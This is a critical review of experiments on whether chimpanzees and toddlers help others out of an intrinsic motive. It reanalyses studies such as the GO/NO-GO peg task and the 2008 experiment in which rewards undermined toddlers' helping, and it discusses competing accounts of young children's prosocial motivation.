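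In the GO group, a stiff cord attached to the peg held the box still, and pulling out the peg freed it. In the NO-GO group, the cord was elastic, and the box worked as long as the peg kept the cord under tension. If the actor pulled out the peg, the box fell flush against the mesh and jammed. A helpful actor should pull the peg more often in the GO group, and a spiteful one more often in the NO-GO group. An actor that just likes pulling pegs should do it equally often in both groups.

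In experiment 1, the researchers randomly assigned six actors to the GO group and seven to the NO-GO group. Unusually, they gave the actors no training, so that none of them would associate the peg with food of their own. At the start of each trial, the experimenter showed the actor about 45 peanuts, poured them into the box and fixed the peg in place. The actor also had a long rope and a towel soaked in fruit juice as distractions. The trial then lasted a minute, and each actor did 16 trials over four sessions.

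At the start, five of the six actors in the GO group (83 per cent) and six of the seven in the NO-GO group (86 per cent) pulled the peg. Both groups then pulled it less and less, and overall they did not differ (P = 0.628). The decline looked like extinction, including a brief spike in pulling at the start of each session. Such spikes are typical when an animal returns after a break to an act that no longer brings a reward.

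Tennie and colleagues next ran what they call a knowledge probe, to test what the actors had learned. The partner was gone, and the actor could cross to the box through an overhead passage and eat the peanuts itself. A GO actor that understood the apparatus would pull the peg before crossing, while a NO-GO actor would leave it alone. Neither group did well. The researchers then trained the actors, first to shake the box, then to deal with the peg and come back to eat, and finally to do the same when they started next to the peg. Two NO-GO actors failed the training, and the other 11 actors went on to experiment 2. This experiment again put a partner at the box, but it added a social control in which the partner sat in a side room and could not use the box.

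| Situation | GO group: pulling frees the box | NO-GO group: pulling jams the box |
|---|---|---|
| With a partner, start of experiment 1 | 83% | 86% |
| Alone, after experiment 1 | 25% | 61% |
| Alone, after training | 96% | 0% |
| With a partner at the box, experiment 2 | 7% (5 of 72 trials) | 15% (9 of 60 trials) |
| Alone, after experiment 2 | 100% | 0% |

(The counts for experiment 2 follow from release rates that Jensen and colleagues gave in their reply.)

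After training, the six chimpanzees in the GO group pulled the peg nearly every time when they could eat the peanuts themselves, but only about one time in fourteen when the peanuts were for somebody else. They pulled it no more often for a partner at the box than for one in the side room.

### Did the actors know what the peg did?

In *Chimpanzee helping is real, not a byproduct*, Melis and colleagues object that the actors did not understand the apparatus. After experiment 1, the NO-GO actors pulled the peg in 61 per cent of trials even though they lost their own peanuts by doing so. Melis and colleagues conclude that the mechanism was too complicated to learn by watching, and that experiment 1 therefore has no bearing on helping.

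Jensen and colleagues accept that the actors may not have understood, but suggest that they may have failed to learn because they weren't motivated. This argument has some merit because an animal doesn't need to understand a mechanism to repeat an act that is followed by something it likes. If the sight of a partner eating were rewarding, every useful pull in the GO group would have earned a small reward, and the habit should have lasted longer there than in the NO-GO group. Instead, it declined in both groups. However, the argument only works if the actors noticed that the partner was getting food.

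Melis and colleagues also object to the training in experiment 2. They argue that the NO-GO actors' perfect score (0 per cent) proves very little. The box already worked in the early steps of these actors' training, so they could ignore the peg and go straight to the food. An actor that knew nothing about the peg would do the same. Melis and colleagues would have preferred a test in which the actors had to attach the peg themselves to make the box work.

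Jensen and colleagues reply that the NO-GO actors pulled the peg in most of their first training trials, so they had to learn to leave it alone. This is a good answer, but a chimpanzee could learn to do that without realising that pulling the peg would also jam the box for somebody else.

The objection doesn't apply to the GO group, whose members clearly knew how to free the box. But the group had only six members, and Melis and colleagues say that such a small sample severely weakens the conclusions. The comparison of six actors with seven in experiment 1 is indeed weak. Melis and colleagues combined earlier studies and found that chimpanzees helped more when the other individual signalled a need, with an average effect of d = 0.73. A simple comparison of six animals with seven would detect a difference of that size only about 22 per cent of the time. The difference would need to be about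 d = 1.7 to have an 80 per cent chance of being detected.

The contrast within the trained GO group is much harder to dismiss, because the same animals went from 96 per cent for themselves to 7 per cent for a partner and back to 100 per cent. This shows that some chimpanzees who know how to help usually don't. It doesn't show that chimpanzees in general have no wish to help, since the group had only six animals, or that these six would have been indifferent to something more serious than peanuts. Tennie and colleagues suggest that a chimpanzee might act to free a groupmate from confinement.

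### Could they see that the partner needed help?

Melis and colleagues also doubt that the partner's need was obvious in the GO/NO-GO experiment. In the 2010 experiment, the partner tried to get a reward that hung in full view. In the GO/NO-GO experiment, the peanuts fell into an opaque trough facing away from the actor, who may not have known whether the partner got any. Jensen and colleagues answer that the box was transparent and that the two chimpanzees were no further apart than in 2010. Both descriptions seem to be right, since the peanuts fell from a transparent box into a metal hopper. The actor could see the food waiting but might not have seen it arrive. This weakens the argument that seeing the partner eat should have kept the habit going.

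Jensen and colleagues then try to show that signals of need made no difference to helping, or even reduced it. In experiment 2 the partners sometimes stamped, clapped or called, and the reply reports that GO actors pulled the peg less often when this happened (P < 0.001). The statistics are wrong. By the reply's own figures, actors pulled the peg slightly more often with signals (2 of 22 trials, or 9 per cent) than without (3 of 50, or 6 per cent).

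The error is the use of McNemar's test, which is for paired observations, such as the same people before and after a treatment. Here it compares the 20 trials that had a signal but no pull with the 3 that had a pull but no signal. The first number is larger only because signals were more common than pulls. Fisher's exact test, which compares how often pulls occurred with and without a signal, gives P = 0.64. With only five pulls in the whole group, there are too few data to determine whether signals made pulls more likely, less likely or neither.

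The combined analysis by Melis and colleagues also has problems. Its samples add up to 89 chimpanzees, but 77 of them come from four overlapping data sets collected at Ngamba Island. For example, all 18 chimpanzees in the second experiment of 2007 had taken part in the first. More importantly, most of the signals were also movements towards the object or the apparatus, so there would be a positive effect whether chimpanzees responded to a partner's need or to the partner's movement.

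Melis and colleagues tried to separate these two explanations using videos of the 2007 experiment in which one chimpanzee could unlock a door for another. They rated how much the chain moved in 37 trials and found that more movement went with slightly less helping (r = −0.29, p = 0.079). But they also suggest that partners pulled harder when no help came. If slow help causes more movement, the correlation would be negative even if a moving chain did attract helpers.

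Their other argument against stimulus enhancement is stronger. If a partner's activity attracts the actor to the peg, actors should have pulled it more often with a partner at the box than with one in the side room, but they didn't. Jensen and colleagues respond that the actors had by then learned that a closed passage meant no food for them and had lost interest, so pulls were too rare for any difference to show up. This is plausible, but it would make experiment 2 evidence only that the actors did not help, and not evidence for stimulus enhancement.

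The GO/NO-GO design also has a flaw that neither side raises. Until the actor pulls the peg, the GO box is stuck, while the NO-GO box shakes noisily and delivers peanuts. Tennie and colleagues nevertheless say that both groups faced the same stimulus, a shaking food box. If noise and movement attract chimpanzees to the peg, they should have increased pulls in the NO-GO group, which could have hidden a modest tendency to help in the GO group. A future version could play the same rattling sound to both groups before the actor can act.

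### Juice for the group

In all these experiments, the researchers chose which chimpanzees to pair. Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2021), in *Chimpanzees behave prosocially in a group-specific manner*, instead let whole groups decide who took part. At the Chimfunshi sanctuary in Zambia, they installed a button that released fruit juice from a fountain about five metres away. The juice flowed only while a chimpanzee held the button down, so that chimpanzee could not drink at the same time. The paper reports 94 chimpanzees in the three groups, but its main analysis covers only the 29 that pushed the button at least three times.

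Over 26 or 27 two-hour sessions per group, the chimpanzees pushed the button for others increasingly often, though the trend was weak (r = 0.15). They pushed significantly less in a control condition where the fountain stood outside the enclosure and no chimpanzee could reach it. The increase over time is the opposite of what happened with the peg on Ngamba Island. If the pushing were just a habit, it should not have increased without a reward.

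But the habit may have been rewarded. After 1,174 of the 3,636 pushes, or about a third, the chimpanzee joined the others at the fountain or moved towards them. Van Leeuwen and colleagues removed these pushes and still found an increase (r = 0.11). However, an occasional mouthful of juice could keep a chimpanzee pushing even when it gets nothing, so the removed pushes could still have influenced the rest. The control condition has the same weakness, because when the fountain was outside, the chimpanzees could not get juice for themselves or give it to others. Van Leeuwen and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the possible motives.

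The groups differed considerably. In one, the chimpanzees that used the button provided juice more often per minute than those in the other two. A fourth group at the sanctuary never took part. The researchers also measured social tolerance by throwing peanuts into each enclosure and counting how many chimpanzees fed close together. In the two more tolerant groups, each push served more chimpanzees. The least tolerant group had more aggression around the fountain, and it favoured relatives more than the only other group with several families did.

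Chimpanzees in a tolerant group may care more about each other, but they can also gather around a fountain without fighting, so one that has pushed the button has a better chance of getting a drink afterwards than it would in a less tolerant group. The differences between groups are therefore not necessarily differences in the wish to help.

They do make it hard to give chimpanzees a single score for helping. When animals in the same group resemble each other, each additional animal provides less new information. Statisticians describe this with an effective sample size,

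n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of animals, m is the number per group, and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between groups. Suppose ρ is 0.2 (an invented but modest value). The 29 chimpanzees in three groups would then be worth about 11 independent ones. If researchers tested only one group, the result could never be worth more than five independent animals, however large the group was. An average from one sanctuary is therefore a poor stand-in for the species.

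The main disagreement here is more likely due to differences between the tasks than to differences between groups of chimpanzees, which Van Leeuwen and colleagues suggest may explain why earlier experiments disagreed. Group differences can hardly explain this disagreement, because the helpful chimpanzees of 2007 and the indifferent ones of 2011 lived at the same sanctuary.

### Seesaws, tools and touchscreens

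Newer work makes it harder to argue that chimpanzees fail to help because they can't understand how their actions affect others. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) strategically manipulate their environment to deny conspecifics access*, Kaufhold, Sánchez-Amaro and colleagues (2024) gave ten sanctuary chimpanzees a seesaw that directed a piece of food to one of two places. Each chimpanzee could reach both places, but a dominant groupmate could reach only one. Before releasing the food, the chimpanzee could pull a rope to tilt the seesaw the other way. Depending on where the groupmate was, the same pull put the food either within the groupmate's reach or out of it.

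The chimpanzees tilted the seesaw in 25.9 per cent of trials when this denied the groupmate access, and in 9.6 per cent when it granted access. This difference already appeared in the first session. They tilted it much more often when they started next to the right rope than when they first had to walk past the food release without pulling it (28.4 against 7.1 per cent). So at least some chimpanzees can take another's access into account when they have a reason to, though self-control limits how often they do. The experiment doesn't show that they are spiteful, since they wanted the food for themselves, and it doesn't test whether they would help when no food of their own was at stake.

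Chimpanzees can fail to help because they don't understand the situation, as Nolte and Call (2021) found in *Targeted helping and cooperation in zoo-living chimpanzees and bonobos*. In one experiment, a chimpanzee could hand a partner a tool but gained nothing by doing so. Only one chimpanzee helped, a mother who gave her daughter a tool twice. In the other experiment, the helper could earn its own reward only by handing over the correct tool, and no chimpanzee did it. Selfishness can't explain why they didn't help when they would have gained from it, so it's a doubtful explanation for the lack of help in the first experiment too.

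Other chimpanzees have passed tools to each other. Yamamoto, Humle and Tanaka (2009), in *Chimpanzees Help Each Other upon Request*, put pairs in adjacent booths and gave each chimpanzee the tool the other needed, a stick or a straw. Melis and colleagues later found a moderate effect of requests in this study (d = 0.46, with nine chimpanzees). Kopp and colleagues describe a follow-up in which helpers had several objects to choose from. Helpers often chose the right tool when they could see their partner's task, but chose at random when they couldn't.

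Stimulus enhancement does not easily explain this result, because a request alone should have drawn the helper to the same tools whether or not it could see the task. The result is good evidence that chimpanzees can understand what another needs. Their motive is less clear, since they seldom helped without a request, and Tennie and colleagues think that chimpanzees in such studies may simply be giving in to begging. Melis (2017), in *The Evolutionary Roots of Prosociality*, replies that people who donate to disaster relief after an appeal may still want to help. That's true, but people may also donate to stop being asked, so helping on request can't show which motive chimpanzees have.

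The most recent experiment tested how chimpanzees perceive interactions between others, not whether they help. Brocard, Berton and colleagues (2025), in *The perception of prosocial agents by chimpanzees and humans*, showed short videos of friendly, neutral and hostile encounters to four chimpanzees and 16 students, who then touched one of the two individuals on a screen. The two species made similar choices. The researchers infer that chimpanzees and humans perceive such encounters similarly but act on them differently. Four chimpanzees are too few to support this conclusion well, and touching a picture for a piece of fruit is very different from helping someone.

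### Which results could serve as a reference

The trained GO group is the best example of animals that know how to help but mostly don't. The researchers recorded the chimpanzees' training, checked their knowledge before and after, and gave them a clear chance to act for themselves or for a partner. Six chimpanzees are too few to represent the species, but the pattern of behaviour is clear. The decline in experiment 1 is a useful second example, of an act that starts out of curiosity and fades when it leads to nothing.

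The choice of the right tool is the best evidence that chimpanzees understand another's need, but it doesn't prove an unselfish motive. The 2010 result with food and tokens is too disputed to serve as such evidence until someone separates the partner's need from its activity at the apparatus. The button experiment is better evidence of how much groups vary than of why any of them gave juice. Handing objects to people, the most familiar result, is reliable enough as behaviour, but the animals' reward history makes it a poor test of an innate drive.

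The door experiment by Warneken and colleagues is the one most worth repeating. It is the best evidence for a drive to help, because neither fading curiosity nor a leftover habit from training would by itself explain how the releases changed over time. But partners were more active at the door when the release was useful, so the chimpanzees may have been responding to the commotion rather than to the partner's need. A repeat with several groups, and with equal activity at the door in both conditions, could show which it was.

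## Why did toddlers who were rewarded for helping help less afterwards?

In 2008, Warneken and Tomasello rewarded some toddlers for five acts of helping, then stopped the rewards and counted how often the toddlers helped after that. Researchers can't know every reward a toddler has received before a study, but they can add rewards under controlled conditions, as this experiment did.

If children help only because helping has brought them rewards, toddlers rewarded in the experiment should afterwards help at least as much as toddlers who got nothing. Both groups bring the same kinds of habits from home, and the rewarded toddlers have had five extra rewards. Once the rewards stop, extinction might lower their helping to the level of the others, but not below it. *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* predicted that it would fall below that level. Psychologists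 call such a drop after rewards end the undermining effect, or overjustification effect. In theory it happens only to people who already wanted to do the activity for its own sake, so finding it in toddlers would suggest that they had wanted to help.

### Five cubes and nine further trials

The experiment included 36 German children between 19 and 21 months old. Each child first got to know the jingling machine from the 2007 experiment, which worked only with cubes. A woman then followed a script much like the one from 2006. She sat at a desk, dropped objects such as markers and paper balls, and reached for them in vain for up to 30 seconds.

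Warneken and Tomasello randomly assigned the children to three groups of 12, which differed in how the woman responded to help. In the reward group, she held out a cube while she was reaching and handed it over in return for the object, saying "For this, you get a cube." In the praise group, she thanked the child by name and added "that's really nice!" In the neutral group, she took the object and carried on without addressing the child.

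After helping five times, the child moved on to the test, nine more trials in which the woman dropped different objects and nobody got cubes or praise. In a pilot, almost all the children had helped almost every time, so the researchers also added a distraction. An assistant set up a toy violin, trumpet or guitar, which lit up and played melodies, in the corner opposite the desk, so a child had to leave the toy and cross the room to help. In 73 per cent of the trials, the child was playing with the toy right up to the moment the object fell.

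| Response to the first five acts of helping | Share of the nine test trials in which children helped |
|---|---|
| A cube | 53% |
| Praise | 81% |
| No response | 89% |

Differences this large between the groups would arise by chance less than once in a hundred experiments (F(2,33) = 5.66). Only two of the 36 children stopped helping altogether, both in the reward group. They don't account for the whole difference, because the other ten rewarded children helped in about 63 per cent of their trials (the group's 53 per cent average is 57 of 108 trials), still well below the neutral group.

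### How large was the drop?

With 12 children per group, the averages are rough estimates. Warneken and Tomasello don't report a range of uncertainty for the gap between the reward and neutral groups, but their published figures are enough to calculate one.

F divides the variation between the groups by the variation within them, and the first part follows from the three averages, whose overall mean is 74.3:

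12 × [(53 − 74.3)² + (81 − 74.3)² + (89 − 74.3)²] / 2 ≈ 4,290

Dividing this by 5.66 gives about 758 for the variation within groups. Its square root, 27.5 percentage points, is the pooled standard deviation. The standard error of a gap between two groups of 12 is then 27.5 × √(2/12), or about 11.2 points. A 95 per cent interval extends about twice that far in each direction:

| Comparison | Gap in percentage points | 95% interval |
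|---|---|---|
| Reward group below neutral group | 36 | 13 to 59 |
| Reward group below praise group | 28 | 5 to 51 |
| Praise group below neutral group | 8 | −15 to 31 |

The calculation assumes that helping varied equally between children in all three groups. That is doubtful, because a group averaging 89 per cent has little room to vary upwards, so the limits are approximate. The drop after rewards was still probably real, but it could have been anywhere from modest to very large.

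The lower end of the range is more believable. With this much spread and groups this small, a gap of less than about 23 points would not have been statistically significant. If the true gap were 20 points, the experiment could have found a significant gap only by overestimating it. Researchers are more likely to publish significant results, so the first small experiment to report an effect tends to overestimate it.

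The results in the last row of the table are consistent with praise lowering helping by 30 points, raising it by 15 or having no effect, so they don't support the claim, common among later authors, that praise does no harm.

### The children who dropped out

The scoring was sound. Neither the woman at the desk nor her assistant knew the hypothesis. Warneken knew it and coded the videos himself, but he coded the test trials first, without knowing which group a child had been in. A second coder agreed with him in every case checked, which isn't surprising because it's easy to see whether a toddler has handed over a marker.

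The selection of children is more of a problem. To get 36 children who helped five times, the researchers had to start with 54. Eight of the others never left their parent, five moved freely around the room but never helped, and five helped between one and four times. Warneken and Tomasello argue that the 13 who never helped experienced no difference between the groups, because the woman had no help to respond to. But in the reward group she held out the cube while she was still reaching, so a child could see the offer without helping.

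This could have biased the comparison. Suppose seeing a cube led a few reluctant toddlers to help five times. Similar toddlers in the neutral group would have dropped out before the test. Those in the reward group would have stayed in, lost interest when the cubes stopped, and lowered that group's average, even though the rewards had not undermined anyone's wish to help.

The bias probably explains only part of the drop. To explain all of it, about five of the 12 rewarded children would have had to help only for cubes and then never again, while the rest helped as much as the neutral group. Only two stopped completely. The rewarded children also needed 6.2 trials on average to help five times, against 6.1 in the neutral group, so the cubes did not make helping noticeably more frequent. The experimenters could easily have avoided the bias by letting every child help a few times before dividing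 the children into groups and offering any cubes.

Another detail may have made the drop look larger. Warneken and Tomasello report in *Supplementary Online Material for Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* that the woman had several objects of each kind. If a child didn't bring back the marker, the woman took another. A child who once stayed with the toy trumpet therefore saw that she could manage without help. Children in every group could see this, but the rewarded children had more occasions to notice it, so a slight initial reluctance could have grown over the nine trials.

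### Payment for things people already like doing

The idea of the undermining effect comes from research on play and puzzles rather than helping. In a classic experiment, Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973) studied children aged three to five who already liked drawing. Some drew to earn a promised reward, some got a surprise reward afterwards, and some got nothing. Later, when the children could choose what to do, only those who had expected a reward drew less than before. Receiving a reward could not by itself have caused the drop, since the children who got a surprise reward did not draw less.

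There are two main explanations. The first, which Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2016) trace to self-perception theory in *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds*, is that people work out their own motives partly by watching what they do. A child who draws for a prize concludes that the prize is her reason for drawing, so she sees no reason to draw when the prizes stop. The second is that people experience a reward as a form of control, like a bribe, and no longer feel they are acting freely. On this view, praise should be harmless or even helpful, because children learn from it that they are good at something without feeling pressured.

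The self-perception explanation is hard to believe for 20-month-olds, because it requires a toddler to reason about why she has been fetching markers. The youngest children in earlier experiments on undermining were about three, so Warneken and Tomasello take their own result as initial evidence that the effect doesn't require abstract social reasoning. They suggest that a child who is offered rewards may come to see the activity as a means to something more valuable. This is more plausible for a toddler, but it's close to saying that she has learned to help to get cubes.

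Two groups of psychologists who pooled the results of many experiments have had a long and bad-tempered dispute over how common the effect is. Cameron and Pierce (1996), in *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation*, defended their analysis of about 100 studies, in which rewards did harm only under "a highly restricted set of conditions" that are easy to avoid. Deci, Ryan and Koestner (2001), in *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, replied that the earlier analysis was flawed and that the group's newest one appeared to repeat its errors.

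The dispute matters more to teachers deciding whether to reward pupils than to the interpretation of the toddler experiment. Both sides accept that some rewards reduce motivation in some circumstances. The toddlers got a tangible reward that they had been led to expect, for something most of them already did readily, which is when the theory predicts harm. Neither side's analysis rules out the 2008 result, but Cameron and Pierce's is a reason not to assume that rewards for helping generally reduce it.

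### Waiting for the next cube

The rewarded toddlers may also have helped less for reasons other than a weaker wish to help, such as disappointment. The woman had given them a cube for an exciting machine five times in a row, then stopped without explanation. A toddler upset by this might prefer to stay with the toy trumpet even if she still cared whether the woman got her pen.

The toddlers may also have learned a trading rule. The woman held out the cube as she reached for her pen and presented the exchange as a deal. A child could learn from this to wait for an offer before handing over the pen.

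Ulber and colleagues saw older children wait like this. In pilot tests for their sharing experiments, three-year-olds who weren't sure whether another gift was coming "simply waited and showed no reaction at all", even after several trials without one. The 2008 data offer some evidence against waiting, because the rewarded toddlers who did help were no slower than the others. But the speed figures leave out trials without help, and a toddler who waited the full 30 seconds for a cube would have counted as not helping.

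The 2008 experiment had no group that received unexpected rewards, which would have been a useful comparison. If the woman had given some toddlers the same five cubes without holding them out first, those toddlers would have had as much to miss when the rewards stopped but less reason to see helping as a trade. A toddler might well start to expect more cubes after the first one or two, though, so a single larger surprise at the end of the first phase would be better.

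### Marbles, dice and stickers

Ulber and colleagues did the most thorough follow-up, though they studied sharing instead of instrumental helping. They ran two experiments, each with 48 three-year-olds. A child and a hand puppet, operated by an experimenter, pulled a rope together to release four marbles. Seemingly by accident, three rolled to the child and one to the puppet. The child could even the split by giving the puppet a marble, but this was a sacrifice because the two were competing to feed as many marbles as possible to a "marble monster".

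In the first experiment, the puppet offered a gift (a balloon, a bracelet or an eraser) for a marble, praised the child for sharing one, or took the marble without comment. Only children who shared in all three of these trials went on to the tests, which had no gifts or praise. They first worked with the puppet for marbles again. Then an adult handed out dice unequally. Finally, the child received six stickers and could give some to the puppet.

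Children who had received gifts shared fewer marbles than either of the other groups, and in the end they also gave away fewer stickers. But the puppet had told them there would be no more gifts, although the box was obviously still full. The three-year-olds might reasonably have shared less because the puppet had stopped sharing with them.

The second experiment was meant to rule out this tit-for-tat. An adult now gave the gifts and the praise, and the puppet behaved in the same way towards everyone. The results were similar but weaker:

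| Test | First experiment: the puppet gives the gifts | Second experiment: an adult gives the gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Marbles earned together | Less sharing after gifts (p = 0.002) | Same direction, not significant (p = 0.075) |
| Dice handed out by an adult | Less sharing after gifts (p = 0.02) | Less sharing after gifts (p = 0.018) |
| Six stickers | Fewer given after gifts (p = 0.02) | No clear difference in number (p = 0.38), but more prompting needed |

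(The p-values are for differences among all three groups.)

The two experiments did not differ significantly, and together they show a clear drop in helping, so the second experiment's result for marbles is not a failure to replicate. These findings make it less likely that tit-for-tat is the whole explanation, both here and for the toddlers in 2008, who had also received their cubes from the person they later stopped helping.

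However, the second experiment introduced a new difference between the groups. While children in the gift group were deciding whether to share, the adult stayed in the room, pointed out that the puppet had only one marble and offered the gift. In the other groups she stayed outside until the child had shared. In the tests with marbles and dice she was outside for every group. Only the gift group therefore went from having an adult ask them to share to deciding without her there, and this alone might have reduced their sharing.

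Ulber and colleagues emphasize that the drop in sharing spread from marbles to dice, which the children had never been rewarded for sharing. Across both experiments, children who had received gifts gave away one die in total over 96 trials, while the others shared in roughly three trials out of ten. The researchers see this as strong evidence that the gifts had weakened a general motive to be fair. But a disappointed child would also share fewer dice, since all the tests took place in one session of about 25 minutes, and a child who had learned that sharing earns a reward would apply the same rule to dice.

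The sticker results are more informative. In the second experiment, the adult who had given the gifts was in the room again for this test, and the children she had rewarded gave the puppet about as many stickers as the others did. The researchers suggest that these children may have hoped for another reward. If so, the gifts had made their sharing depend on whether someone who might reward them was present, rather than simply weakening their motive to share. That fits a trading rule at least as well as it fits undermining.

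### Rewards for older children

Other research seems to contradict the 2008 result. When Guttmann and colleagues promised four- and five-year-olds a reward for helping, more of them helped. Hao and Du (2021), in *Preschoolers' Helping Motivations*, found much the same with 477 Chinese children between three and five. The children could play with toys or sort red and green cards for a sick child in hospital, and they sorted more cards if the experimenter had promised them stickers.

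Hao and Du say the difference arose because the toddlers in the 2008 experiment got their rewards only after they had helped, and so came to think that they had helped for the reward. But those toddlers also saw the cube before they helped. A simpler explanation is that Guttmann's team and Hao and Du measured helping while a reward was still available, whereas the 2008 test began after the rewards had ended. A reward can increase an activity while it is available and reduce it afterwards. An available reward doesn't always increase helping, though, since Warneken and colleagues found no clear effect on 18-month-olds in 2007.

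Before 2008, the only evidence that rewards undermine helping came from Fabes and colleagues (1989), who gave schoolchildren aged six to 12 a similar task, sorting coloured paper for children in hospital. They also asked the schoolchildren's mothers what they thought of using rewards in bringing up children. According to *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas* (Zapata Ramírez, 2024), a psychology thesis from Medellín, Colombia, the later drop in helping appeared mainly in rewarded children whose mothers approved of rewards. Among children whose mothers disapproved, rewarded children sorted about as much paper as unrewarded ones.

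If rewards undermine helping mainly in children who are used to rewards at home, the effect depends on the child's history of rewards. This complicates the usual interpretation, that rewards simply weaken a natural wish to help. Warneken and Tomasello chose 20-month-olds partly because children of that age have had less experience of being rewarded by adults. Based on the 1989 study, they should have found a smaller effect, but they found a large one. Perhaps the drop has a different cause in toddlers, or perhaps even toddlers have learned enough about rewards to show the effect. The researchers did not ask the parents about rewards at home, so we can't tell from their data.

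Zapata Ramírez also repeated the toddler experiment with 51 four-year-olds, using play money as the reward. Three children, all in the praise group, did not help often enough to reach the test. In the test, after the play money had stopped, all 18 rewarded children helped in all nine trials, as did 13 of the 14 remaining praised children and 15 of the 16 who had got no response.

If a sixth of rewarded four-year-olds stopped helping completely, as two of the 12 toddlers had, the chance that all 18 would continue is only about 4 per cent. So the thesis is reasonable evidence that rewards don't put four-year-olds off such easy tasks. It says much less about toddlers, and there are several possible reasons for the different result besides age:

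- The experimenter handed over the money only after the child had helped, so at least the first payment was a surprise.
- Almost every child in every group helped every time. The task may have been so easy that even a weakened motive was enough, which is the problem Warneken and Tomasello had met in their pilot.
- The musical toys were probably less of a temptation for the rewarded children, who played with them in about 53 per cent of trials on average, compared with 81 per cent in the neutral group.

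The last figure could also mean that the rewarded children had a perfect record partly because they hoped to earn more money, and not only because they were willing to help.

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication with 20-month-olds, yet the result is now presented as established fact. The 2021 monograph *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior*, for example, states that attempts to reward toddlers for helping undermine their helpfulness, and cites only the 2008 experiment.

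Research on infants gives good reason to be careful with single small experiments. In 2007 Hamlin and colleagues reported that babies preferred a character who helped another up a hill to one who got in the way. *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* describes a standardised attempt by many laboratories to repeat the finding, after smaller attempts had given mixed results. It tested 567 babies in 37 laboratories and found no preference for the helper, according to PsyPost's *Are babies moral blank slates?* These experiments tested whom babies like, not whether toddlers help, so they aren't evidence against the undermining effect. But the infant finding had a far longer record of follow-up studies than the toddler experiment has, and the large attempt still didn't reproduce it.

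### Enjoying the act or wanting the result

If a large replication confirmed the drop and ruled out disappointment and trading, we would know that the rewards weakened a motive the toddlers already had, but not whether that motive was an intrinsic drive to help. In the 1973 experiment, rewards spoiled children's enjoyment of drawing, even though nobody needed their drawings. Toddlers might simply enjoy carrying things to people, rather than have a drive to help them, and rewards could spoil that enjoyment too.

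The 2008 experiment had no control trials like the deliberate throws in the 2006 experiment. Adding them to the test phase could help tell these motives apart by showing whether earlier rewards reduce only helpful fetching or all fetching.

The drop would not show that the motive was innate, either. Ulber and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't distinguish a motive that was intrinsic from the beginning from one that children partly picked up from others in their first three years and then made their own. Toddlers of 20 months have also had some time to do this, though less.

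The children who got no reward are in some ways better evidence than those who got cubes. Toddlers in the neutral group helped a stranger five times and got no thanks. They then had nine more chances to help the same unresponsive woman, and on average they took eight, although helping usually meant leaving a toy that lit up and played music. If toddlers help mainly because they expect the person they help to be pleased with them, this treatment should have discouraged them. The result doesn't rule out a habit learned at home, which might survive 14 trials without thanks, or the influence of the parent who sat in the room throughout. But the children's persistence would count in favour of a wish to help even if the undermining effect of rewards turned out not to exist.

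## What do toddlers want when they help?

In the 2008 experiment, toddlers kept handing things to a woman who never thanked them. They may have wanted her to have her marker, enjoyed joining in, wanted to see the drawing continue, or hoped that someone would think well of them. Psychologists have considered each of these as the immediate motive for helping.

### Four accounts of the same act

Warneken and Tomasello believe that toddlers are concerned about the person who needs help. The psychologist Robert Hepach has worked with Tomasello to test this. In *A New Look at Children's Prosocial Motivation*, Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2013) argue more specifically that toddlers care more about seeing the person helped than about doing the helping themselves.

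Markus Paulus, Jeremy Carpendale and others think toddlers help mainly because they like doing things with other people. Pletti, Scheel and Paulus (2017), in *Intrinsic Altruism or Social Motivation*, point out that adults encourage children from infancy to take part in shared tasks. Toddlers may therefore enjoy both the company and doing what an adult seems to be asking. Carpendale and colleagues warn against looking only at short stretches of behaviour. Paulus (2019), in *Is young children’s helping affected by helpees’ need?*, recounts that a toddler who helps with the laundry by putting it into a box may soon take it out again.

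Michael and Székely (2017), in *Goal Slippage*, suggest that toddlers take over the other person's goal as their own. A child who sees an adult reaching for a marker works out that the goal is for the marker to end up in the adult's hand. According to a theory called common coding, the brain represents events we see in the same format as events we bring about. Thinking of the outcome therefore starts to trigger an action that would produce it, and the child hands over the marker. Michael and Székely distinguish this from "goal contagion", in which the child would catch the adult's own wish to get the marker, and so might keep it. They admit that their account has gaps. For example, there are many ways to get a marker into someone's hand, and it isn't clear how seeing the goal would lead the child to choose one.

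Finally, toddlers may want approval. Researchers mostly treat this as an explanation to rule out, but Michael and Székely describe a version in which a toddler notices that the adult expects help and prefers to do what people expect of her. This doesn't require her to think about her reputation.

The four accounts make different predictions:

| Motive | Someone else helps first | Nobody is watching | An object is out of place but not needed | The child has no contact with the person |
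|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for the person | The child is satisfied | Helps as usual | Leaves it | Helps as usual |
| Joint activity | The child has missed a chance to join in | Helps if the two can still do something together | May bring it anyway, as a game | Helps less |
| Goal slippage | The child is satisfied | Helps as usual | Leaves it | Helps as usual |
| Approval | The child has missed a chance to get credit | Helps less | Leaves it, unless tidying earns thanks | Helps if someone else might approve |

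Concern and goal slippage make the same predictions in all four situations. Michael and Székely propose separating them by observing what children do when the adult loses interest halfway through. A concerned child should stop helping, while a child who has taken over the goal should carry on, or even protest.

### When someone else helps first

People's pupils widen when they are aroused, whether pleasantly or unpleasantly. In *Young Children Are Intrinsically Motivated to See Others Helped*, Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2012) used pupil size to test whether two-year-olds stay aroused until they have helped or calm down as soon as anyone helps.

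Each of the 36 children looked into a large model house through a screen made to look like a window. A man inside was stacking cans or drawing. He dropped the last can, or his crayon, and reached for it. The parent then carried the child into the house, where the man was still reaching. Twelve children were free to help, and ten of them did. Parents held back the other 24. For half of these, a second adult picked up the object after the few seconds that the free children had typically needed, and for the other half nobody did. Before and after going inside, the children watched the same coloured bubbles while an eye tracker measured their pupils.

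When nobody had helped, the children's pupils were on average 11 per cent wider afterwards than before. The increase was 4 per cent both for children who were free to help and for those who saw somebody else do it. Hepach and colleagues argue that children who wanted credit would have stayed aroused when another person got it.

This is a sensible argument, but it depends on finding no difference between two groups of 12. Judging by the published averages and spreads, the 95 per cent interval for that difference extends about 5 percentage points either way, and the gap between help and no help was only 7 points. The experiment could therefore have missed a fairly strong wish to be the one who helps.

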